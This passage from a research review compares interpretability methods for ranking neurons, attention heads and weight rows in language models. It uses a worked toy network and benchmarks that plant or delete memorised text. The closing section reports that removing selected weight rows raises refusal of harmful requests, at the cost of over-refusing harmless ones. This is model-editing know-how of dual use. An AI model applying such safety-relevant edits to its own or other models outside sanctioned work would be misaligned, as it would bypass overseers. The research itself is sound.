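|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six statistics and probes, average per method | Layer components, BERT | Parts of speech | 10 to 50 of 768 | 0.09–0.27 | 0.02 |
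| Probeless and elastic-net probe, best case | Layer components, BERT | Parts of speech | 10 to 50 of 768 | 66% | under 3% |
| L1 and L2 probes | Feed-forward neurons, Gemma 3 4B | Wrong answers | 4 to 10 of 348,160 | 0–25% | under 0.01% |
| Mean activation and relevance propagation | Weight rows, two 8B models | Next-token prediction | 30% | 0.01–0.21 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients | Weight rows, two 8B models | Next-token prediction | 30% | 0.49–0.55 | 0.18 |
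| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients | Weight rows, four models | Refusal | 1% | 0.03–0.06 | 0.005 |
| Attribution patching and real patching | Attention heads, Llama-3.1-70B | Completing patterns | 20 to 150 of 5,120 | 90–95% | 0.4–3% |
| Patching with two output measures | Attention heads | Step-by-step reasoning | varies | 0.075 | not given |

None of these studies compares a probe's top units with those of a gradient-based method or an intervention. The engineer needs this comparison most, because it would show how often the model uses the units a probe selects. The closest evidence is indirect. Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons that probes had selected in M-BERT and XLM-R, but did not rank neurons by intervention. In Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues found few autoencoder features that both responded strongly to a concept and made the model produce it.

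Researchers have hardly compared concept-specific activation statistics with interventions either, and they have measured the overlap between these statistics and probes mainly in models with 768 neurons per layer. Attribution patching takes little compute, and a probe can use activations from the same prompts, so compute requirements don't explain these gaps.

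## Finding out why two methods disagree

An overlap figure shows how much two lists differ, but not why. The reasons are easier to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that four neurons feed a single output, y, which measures how strongly the model acts on a concept:

y = 0.1h₂ + 3h₃ + 2 min(1, h₄)

Neuron h₁ has no connection to the output, and the last term stops growing once h₄ reaches 1. All four neurons average 0 when the concept is absent. When it is present, their averages are the ones in the table, so y is 0.1 + 0.6 + 2 = 2.7. Each neuron varies randomly around its average, independently of the others. The scores in the last three rows are calculated with every neuron at its average, and bold marks the highest score in each row.

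| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the concept | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Difference in means | **5** | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Linear probe weight | 0.2 | **100** | 5 | 2 |
| Local gradient | 0 | 0.1 | **3** | 0 |
| Zero ablation (fall in y) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **2** |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **2** |

Difference in means picks h₁ because it shifts the most. But its noise is as large as the shift, so h₁ alone identifies the concept correctly only 69 percent of the time. When the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe weights each neuron by its difference in means divided by its variance. For h₂ that weight is 1/0.01 = 100, and h₂ alone identifies the concept almost perfectly.

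The local gradient is largest for h₃, because y rises by 3 for each unit increase in h₃. The gradient for h₄ is 0, because h₄ is at 2, past the point where the last term stops growing. But zeroing h₄ lowers y by 2, from 2.7 to 0.7. Integrated gradients also gives h₄ a score of 2, because it averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2.

All five scores are correct, but they measure different things. The concept shifts h₁ the most and is easiest to decode from h₂, while y is most sensitive to small changes in h₃ and gets its largest contribution from h₄. An engineer who wants to detect the concept should read h₂, but deleting h₂ would remove only 0.1 of the 2.7. The local gradient is wrong only if someone uses it to estimate the effect of ablation, because it then predicts that removing h₄ will change nothing.

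### Baseline, output, data and k

Two runs of the same method can also disagree if their settings differ. Suppose the engineer replaces each neuron with its average over a dataset in which half the examples contain the concept. The average of h₄ is then 1, and min(1, 1) equals min(1, 2), so mean ablation gives h₄ a score of 0. The top neuron is now h₃, which scores 0.3.

The same thing happens in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected twelve feed-forward neurons for each question by their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all twelve lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But replacing their activations with those from other capital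 questions changed almost nothing. The model depends on these activations, but they are nearly the same for every capital: they were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their average by only about 0.12 from question to question. Zeroing a set of these neurons on ten new questions lowered the preference by 24 percent, so deleting them to remove a fact about Paris would affect other capitals about as much.

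The choice of output also affects which neurons matter. If the engineer records only whether y is above 1, h₄ is the one neuron that matters, because y falls to 0.7 without h₄ but stays at 2.1 without h₃. If the threshold is 0.5, no single neuron matters, because y is above 0.5 even without h₄.

Changing the text can move a neuron in or out of saturation. On the original examples, gradient times activation gives 0.6 for h₃ and 0 for h₄. On a set of texts where h₄ averages 0.5, the last term still increases with h₄, so h₄ scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and ranks first.

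The number of units selected, k, can even make two methods agree. The probe and the local gradient have different top neurons, but for k = 2 they both list h₂ and h₃ by coincidence. If the engineer divides each activation by its standard deviation before training the probe, the probe's weights become 1, 10, 1 and 2, and h₄ replaces h₃ in its top two.

### Correlated units

If we add a neuron c that always equals h₄ but has no connection to the output, difference in means gives c and h₄ the same score, and an L1 probe may select either. Zeroing c does not change the output. If the probe happens to select c and ablation selects h₄, the lists differ even though both methods have found the same signal. The "hallucination neurons" may be a real example of this.

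Correlation can also cause disagreement among methods that all measure effects on the output. To compute a Shapley value, a researcher has to decide what it means for a neuron to be missing. If missing neurons take a fixed reference value, h₄ gets all the credit for the last term and c gets none. If the researcher instead estimates missing neurons from the ones that remain, knowing c is as good as knowing h₄, so the two share the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call these the interventional and conditional versions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined unless the researcher specifies the version.

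### Redundant copies

We now add h₅, a copy of h₄ that does affect the output, and change the last term to 2 min(1, h₄ + h₅). When the concept is present, both neurons are at 2 and y is still 2.7.

Zeroing either h₄ or h₅ alone doesn't change y, because the other still supplies more than the 1 needed. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore gives both a score of 0 and ranks h₃ first. Integrated gradients raises both from zero together, so their sum reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path. The slope is 2 for that quarter and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by each neuron's activation of 2 gives each a score of 1. Deleting both neurons cuts y from 2.7 to 0.7, a drop equal to the sum of their integrated gradients scores.

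Integrated gradients succeeds here only because both neurons change. If h₅ stays at 2 while h₄ goes from 0 to 2, the slope is zero throughout, and h₄ scores 0, as it does under ablation.

After the engineer deletes both neurons, a probe can still read the concept from h₂ almost perfectly, even though the model has lost about three quarters of its response to the concept.

### Self-repair

Unlike a copy such as h₅, which is active in the intact network, a backup may stay inactive until another unit fails. Suppose h₅ instead equals 2 − h₄ whenever the concept is present. It is then 0 in the intact network. Zeroing h₄ raises it to 2, so y stays at 2.7. In the intact network, this backup's activation, gradient and ablation effect are all 0, like those of a dead neuron, but zeroing both h₄ and h₅ lowers y to 0.7.

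*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a silent backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score that uses only these measurements of the intact model can distinguish them.

Self-repair is the tendency of later layers to make up for an ablated part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) noticed it when two measures of importance disagreed in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score drops when the layer's output is replaced with its value on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt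 later layers.

Later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Rankings by direct effect and by ablation will therefore disagree about such layers even if both are measured perfectly.

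Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when they remove a head, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

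Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the logit is 15 and rescaling enlarges it by 2 percent. That adds 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that across many layers, rescaling offsets an average of around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation changes the stream's size the most, so the measured repair also depends on the choice of replacement value.

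They also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's effect, and do so less when the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a fixed list of backup neurons would miss most of them. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also questions the idea that backups step in after a deletion. It finds that components that oppose the output are already coupled to the main heads in the intact model, so when the main heads' output falls, the opposition falls too. If that is right, some apparent backups hold no second copy of the concept, and deleting them would remove opposition to the behaviour.

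Other units clearly do carry the behaviour. GPT-2 Small has three attention heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring each remaining head's ablation effect twice, with the three main heads in place and with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depths and caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent,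 so general damage to the network doesn't expose the backups. The method does need a reasonable initial list of the main heads to remove.

### The same problem with inputs

Researchers had already studied disagreement among methods that score a model's inputs, such as words, pixels or the columns of a loan application. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. On tables of personal data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. The pairs measure different things, since the first measures slope and the second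 also takes into account how far the input is from a baseline.

The size of the unit may also affect how much methods agree. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that perturb the input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. These are different pairs of methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

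In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve such disagreements. Of the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work, half used personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and 36 percent had no clear way to decide.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular estimate of Shapley values. Besides completeness, these methods share linearity, which means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Someone who sees only an input's score may want to infer how the output responds to small changes in that input. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no rule for doing so can guarantee better results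 than guessing.

The worked network shows why. In its original form, the score of h₄ depends only on the last term's values at 0 and 2, so it would be 2 whether that term was rising, falling or flat near 2. The plain gradient correctly shows that a small change there does nothing, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing h₄. In tests on eight datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance on questions about local changes. Simpler local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then changing the input and looking at the output.

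Sarpong and Commey conclude from such work that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same definition of a missing input, baseline, path and distribution of perturbations. Otherwise it reflects the researchers' choices. Their checklist has ten items for authors to report, including these settings, the exact output being explained, the random seeds and the known ways the method can fail.

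Their survey explicitly leaves out the internal workings of networks, but much of it applies to them too. Zhang and colleagues point out that attribution methods for inputs and for internal components largely use the same techniques. The part of a network above a given layer is a function of that layer's units, so saturation, dependence on the baseline and the limits of complete scores also affect attributions to those units.

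Self-repair is different because later units can react to an intervention, while the words of a prompt stay the same. Probes and activation statistics also fall outside the framework, since they don't score an output and no choice of baseline will make them compute the same quantity as ablation. Applying the rule literally to internal units would mean dismissing every disagreement between a probe and an ablation as a product of the researcher's choices, including informative ones. In the worked network, for example, the disagreement about h₂ shows that the concept is easy to read there but the output hardly depends on it.

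### A procedure for diagnosing disagreement

Sarpong and Commey suggest a short protocol for disagreements about inputs. Before reporting a real disagreement, researchers check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare the methods' baselines and definitions of a missing input, and measure each method's approximation error against a more thorough run. Disagreements about internal units require one more step because of redundancy and self-repair.

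1. Align the settings. Use the same output, the same vector in the same layer, the same replacement value, the same examples and the same k. A probe has no output or replacement value to align, so only its units, examples and k can match.
2. Rerun each method with new random seeds and new samples of text, and give approximate methods more steps. Only disagreement beyond this instability needs another explanation.
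3. Ablate groups as well as single units, and compare each group with a layer-matched random group of the same size.
4. Treat whatever disagreement remains as a fact about the model.

Testing every subset is possible only for short lists. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, all of which Yavuz tested, but fifty units have about 10¹⁵. The engineer can still learn a lot by zeroing just three groups of neurons. The two lists of fifty share twelve neurons, so 38 appear only on the activation-statistic list and 38 only on the ablation list. The engineer can zero each group of 38 separately, and then both together.

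| Statistic's 38 | Ablation's 38 | Both groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Large effect | Same as ablation's 38 alone | The statistic's neurons respond to the concept, but the model does not use them |
| No effect | No effect | Large effect | The two groups are redundant |
| Large effect | Large effect | About the sum | Each method missed neurons that matter |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The twelve shared neurons are enough, or units on neither list compensate |

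In the last case, the engineer can zero all 88 neurons and then look for other units whose ablation effect has grown, as Gong and colleagues do with attention heads.

The procedure settles most of the disagreement in the worked network with its active copy, h₅. Aligning the settings means replacing the local gradient with integrated gradients from zero, which accounts for saturation. Integrated gradients and single ablation still disagree about h₄ and h₅ after both are rerun. Zeroing either neuron alone has no effect, but zeroing both lowers y by 2, so the cause is redundancy. The probe still favors h₂, which is a fact about the network.

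### When the lists still differ

One of two possible explanations for disagreement that remains after these checks is that a method is wrong. This is easiest to test when both methods predict the result of the same intervention, because the engineer can then run it. The local gradient predicts that removing h₄ from the original network will change nothing, but removing it lowers y by 2. Probes don't predict the effects of interventions, so ablation cannot show that a probe's result about what can be decoded is wrong.

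The other explanation is that the model has no unique set of units for the concept. In the network with two active copies, either h₄ or h₅ is sufficient to produce the last term, so removing the term requires deleting both. A method that looks for a small sufficient set could correctly return either neuron. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly found that several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

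Yavuz looked for alternative sets of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had an intermediate step, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, *France*. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing twelve random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested every subset of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

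These alternatives were much more common when the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff between weak and strong was chosen after looking at some of the data.

A weak preference is also easier to overturn, so these subsets may not be spare copies like h₄ and h₅. In Yavuz's data, the summed effects of single neurons predicted the effects of groups fairly well, which wouldn't happen if most of the neurons were interchangeable copies. It seems more likely that many neurons each shift the answer a little, and that any large enough group of them can change it. But Yavuz searched only among twelve neurons per question, so there may be alternatives elsewhere in the model.

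A concept may also have no unique set of neurons because neurons are the wrong units for it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. If a concept lies along a direction spread evenly over a hundred neurons, a list of ten is an arbitrary sample of them. Two methods could then return lists with no neurons in common, each capturing a tenth of the same direction. Later evidence that editing random locations can work as well as editing chosen ones would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a method that picked the wrong neurons. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need a network in which they already know where the information is.

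## Testing a ranking against planted information and by intervention

Researchers can know where a network stores information if they put it there themselves. Chang and colleagues did this in a benchmark called INJ (for injection). Their second benchmark, DEL (for deletion), uses text that a model memorised during its ordinary training. Nobody knows which neurons store that text, so Chang and colleagues judge a list of neurons by what the model forgets when those neurons are removed.

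### Planting a sentence

INJ uses the 156 definitions of new things mentioned earlier, with a fresh copy of the model for each sentence. The test has four steps:

1. Choose 0.1 or 1 percent of the model's value vectors at random, across all layers.
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the average loss falls below 0.05, which means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95 percent.
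3. Run an attribution method on the trained copy and keep its top k percent of neurons in every layer.
4. Compute recall, the share of the planted neurons that appear on the list.

Chang and colleagues tested five methods. Activations scores a neuron by the size of its activation times the length of its value vector. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence. The third method is integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn masks. Slimming puts an L1 penalty on the mask values, and Hard Concrete pushes them towards exactly 0 or 1.

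The table shows recall in percent when 0.1 percent of the vectors hold the sentence. The first number in each cell is for a list of the same size, and the second is for a list five times as long.

| Method | GPT2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
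| Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

Every method does far better than chance, since random lists of the same two lengths find only 0.1 and 0.5 percent of the planted neurons. The first number in each cell understates how well the methods do, because each method has to pick the same number of neurons in every layer, while the planted ones are spread unevenly. In GPT2, with about three planted neurons per layer, even a perfect method would find only about 78 percent of the planted neurons with the shorter list.

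The learned masks were clearly the best in the three larger models. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask is trained on many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron individually. The masks lead on both benchmarks, but the order of the other methods differs. Chang and colleagues conclude that the whole order is the same, with Activations last, yet in both Pythia models Activations found more of these planted neurons than integrated gradients did. Activations also took only about 0.3 seconds to score every neuron for one memorised text in Pythia-6.9B, compared with one minute for Hard Concrete, 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for Zero-Out.

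The vectors were harder to find when the sentence was planted in more of them. With the sentence planted in 1 percent of vectors and a list of the same number of vectors, recall was 30 to 50 percent for Hard Concrete, 4 to 21 percent for integrated gradients and 2 to 8 percent for Activations. Different random seeds and a larger set of 328 definitions barely changed the results for GPT2.

### Does planted storage resemble natural storage?

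High recall shows that a method can find weights that stored a sentence in this particular way. Ordinary training can change any weight in the model, including the key vectors and the attention heads, and can put information wherever it is most useful, while INJ restricts the sentence to randomly chosen value vectors. INJ also teaches the model one sentence in isolation, so nothing encourages the model to share neurons between related texts, as it might when it learns billions of sentences together.

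Training a few vectors so intensively may also leave traces that have little to do with the sentence. For example, if training makes the planted vectors longer, the Activations score will rise for those neurons on any text, because the score includes the vector's length. That could explain some of the method's success on the Pythia models. Running the method on an unrelated sentence in the same trained copy would test this. If recall stayed high, the method would be detecting traces of the training rather than the stored sentence.

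Low recall is also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vectors they trained may contribute nothing to reproducing the sentence. A method that correctly left these out would have lower recall. To reduce this problem, they planted the sentence in fewer vectors, so that each one was more likely to be necessary, and recall rose.

A memorised sentence also differs from a concept such as French or the plural. Chang and colleagues distinguish reproducing a text word for word from knowing a fact, which a person can ask about in many ways. A method that is good at finding memorised text could be poor at finding facts or concepts.

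### Deleting a text the model already knew

DEL uses text that the model has already memorised instead of artificially stored information. Chang and colleagues collected 505 texts that each Pythia model had memorised and 105 that GPT2-XL had, including poems, software licences, web addresses and contact details. Given the first 32 tokens of a Pythia text, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. They set aside five texts per model for tuning. For each remaining text, they used each method to select 0.1 or 0.5 percent of the neurons in every layer except the first, set those neurons to zero, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly.

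The other memorised texts serve as a control. Removing the neurons on a good list should erase the target text but not the others. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5 percent of neurons, first for the target and then averaged over the other texts.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
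| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B erased 57.7 percent of the target text's tokens and hardly affected general language modelling. But it also erased an average of 14.7 percent of the other 499 texts. Someone who removed these neurons to delete one person's contact details would also damage a large amount of other memorised material.

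Integrated gradients looks more selective, though partly because it removes less of the target. It is fairer to compare lists of neurons that cause about the same amount of forgetting. In Pythia-6.9B, removing Hard Concrete's top 0.1 percent of neurons lowers accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other texts, close to the result for integrated gradients with five times as many neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which lowers accuracy by 30.3 points on the target and 2.1 on other texts, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

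The other texts that the model forgot tended to be related to the target text. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons Hard Concrete selected for one postal address also made the model forget other addresses, and similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from such sources, so the model may have learned them together. The method may have failed to find the neurons specific to one text, or there may be no such neurons. DEL cannot distinguish these explanations, and INJ doesn't help because each copy of the model learns only one planted sentence. Planting several related sentences in known, separate places in the model would be a more direct test.

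The DEL results also confirm that the effects of removing single neurons are a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Zero-Out measures the exact effect of setting each neuron to zero alone, yet it was not the best method for erasing the target or for sparing other texts. The effect of removal also depends on which layers the neurons are in. Chang and colleagues ranked GPT2-XL's neurons with integrated gradients and removed about 300 of them, either from a single layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading them out erased far more of the target than removing them from any single layer, except for one near the bottom of the model, where removal erased a comparable amount but also damaged the other texts.

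The benchmark favours the learned masks in one respect, because it tests neurons by setting them to zero, as the masks' training does. Replacing the neurons with their average values might produce a different order.

### Removing what a ranking calls unimportant

If a ranking is right, removing the units at the bottom should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues tested both ends of seven rankings on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They set whole rows of the attention and feed-forward matrices to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

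For a ranking S and a share k of the rows, they define the validity gap as

Gap(S, k) = perplexity without the top k − perplexity without the bottom k

A good ranking should have a large positive gap, and a random one should have a gap near zero. Zeroing many rows can break a model just by putting it in a state that never occurred in training. Eswar and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes this general damage, because both sides of the gap involve zeroing the same number of rows.

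The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30 percent of the rows removed. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6. "Magnitude" ranks rows by the average size of their weights. Wanda, a method developed for shrinking models, also accounts for the size of the inputs those weights multiply. The consensus ranking averages each row's rank under relevance propagation and integrated gradients. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities, calculated from the published figures.

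| Ranking | Bottom 30% removed | Top 30% removed | Difference in log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |

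The three gradient-based rankings are much better than the others at identifying rows the model doesn't need. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows ranked lowest by mean activation therefore leaves the model slightly worse than uniform guessing.

The validity gap is a poor way to choose among the good rankings. It depends almost entirely on the perplexity of a model that is already ruined, so the difference between 1.4 million and 8.3 million has little practical meaning. Relevance propagation has by far the largest gap on Llama-3.1-8B, although removing its bottom rows does more than eight times as much damage as removing those of integrated gradients. On Gemma-3-12B, the random ranking has a gap of about −3 billion, far larger in magnitude than relevance propagation's gap of 2.4 million. Taking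 logarithms or looking only at the damage from removing the bottom rows gives a more sensible order.

Pruning by even the best rankings removes something the model needs. When the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows were removed, the model's average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 0.67 to 0.39 with the consensus ranking and 0.38 with integrated gradients. A ruined model scores about 0.3. When only 10 percent were removed, accuracy stayed above 0.58 with both rankings.

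### Stability and agreement as signs of a good ranking

A ranking that stays the same on new data can still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistakes every time. Researchers often trust stable rankings because stability is easy to measure, but Eswar and colleagues' results are strong evidence against doing so. The two most stable rankings they tested were Wanda and mean activation, with rank correlations of 0.9998 and 0.994 between 8 and 128 text samples. The correlation was 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation.

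Agreement between methods looks more promising, since the consensus ranking did less damage than either of its parts on four of the five models. Eswar and colleagues ran several controls to find out why. The first kept a method's number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random. With integrated gradients' layer counts, the random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows the method chose, so it matters which rows are chosen. With relevance propagation's layer counts, the random rows gave 459, which is better than the 830 for the method's own rows. By this measure, relevance propagation picked good layers but was no better than chance at picking rows within them.

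Another control averaged the relevance-propagation ranks with shuffled integrated-gradient ranks. This gave a perplexity of 119, much better than relevance propagation alone. Relevance propagation may place a few essential rows near the bottom of its ranking, so almost any change to the list helps. Removing only the 5 percent of rows it ranked lowest raised perplexity to 71, compared with 13 for integrated gradients. Some of the benefit of the consensus could therefore come from diluting these mistakes, but real agreement adds more, because the unshuffled consensus gave a perplexity of 66.1.

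Eswar and colleagues also removed only the rows that both methods ranked in the bottom 30 percent. Perplexity was 10.7, almost the same as for the unedited model. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 18.6 to 20.9. These results suggest that agreement between the methods identifies rows that are safe to remove. However, fewer rows appear in both lists than in either one, and removing just the bottom 5 percent of the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 12.6, so the 10.7 may partly reflect how few rows were removed.

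The opposite set, the rows that relevance propagation chose but integrated gradients did not, gave a perplexity of 28.0, better than the consensus ranking's 66.1. Removing the rows that only relevance propagation ranked near the top also did more damage than removing the consensus ranking's top rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than those on which they agree.

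List length matters here too. The two methods share about two thirds of their lists, so the rows chosen only by relevance propagation would be about a tenth of the model. Removing a tenth of the rows by the consensus ranking gives a perplexity of 16.2, which is better than 28.0, so the result is weak evidence that disagreement is a better guide than agreement. But removing even 5 percent of rows at random gave a perplexity of 5,647, so the result does show that a row can be dispensable even if only one method selects it. An engineer who accepted only the units on both lists would probably reject many correct ones.

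### Rows that strengthen refusal when removed

General language ability is not a concept in the sense used here, and a ranking that finds generally important rows may still miss those for a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues therefore looked for rows whose removal makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. They used the contrastive scores described earlier, favouring rows that push the model towards complying, and penalised rows that matter to language in general.

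They calculated the scores from 64 matched pairs of prompts for each of five topics, then tested the edited models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. For each method and topic, they tried at least 36 combinations of list length and penalty. They reported the combination that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones to at most 10 percent and perplexity to at most 100. One of the 70 cases needed a looser limit. Choosing the best of many settings makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic, although neighbouring settings usually gave rates within 0.1 to 0.2 of those reported.

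On the topics of hate and crime, removing the rows chosen by relevance propagation, integrated gradients or their consensus raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to between 82% and 95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Removing random rows produced refusal rates of only 5% to 38% across the five topics, even with settings chosen separately for them.

This shows that removing the chosen rows is enough to strengthen refusal. To test whether the choice of rows matters, Eswar and colleagues compared the rows chosen by relevance propagation with three layer-matched controls per topic.

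| Topic | Rows removed | Refusal rate, chosen rows | Refusal rate, layer-matched random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 |

The gaps are much too large to be due to chance, so the chosen rows do differ from their neighbours. But the gaps overstate the improvement over the unedited model, which already refused 0.488 of the hate requests. Removing the chosen rows raised that share by about 0.33, while the gap from the control is 0.54.

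The controls for medical and legal requests are harder to interpret. Removing 10 percent of rows at random from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity above 20,000, and a model in that state may produce text that no classifier would recognise as a refusal. The random rows can also include ones that matter for language in general, which the chosen rows avoid. A fairer control would remove random rows that come from the same layers and matter equally little for language, with perplexity reported alongside the refusal rate.

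The edits also had large side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. The model had become more likely to refuse in general, though this hardly showed on the easier harmless prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the edits for hate and crime. It fell to almost zero after the edits for medical and legal requests that removed about 10 percent of the rows.

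Another worry is that the score measures the model's preference for opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the classifier that judges the result may respond to the same words. The edits for hate and crime also raised refusal to between 0.76 and 0.98 on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests in 45 categories, so the model is less likely to have learned only the opening words. Eswar and colleagues still recommend a judge that does not depend on those words.

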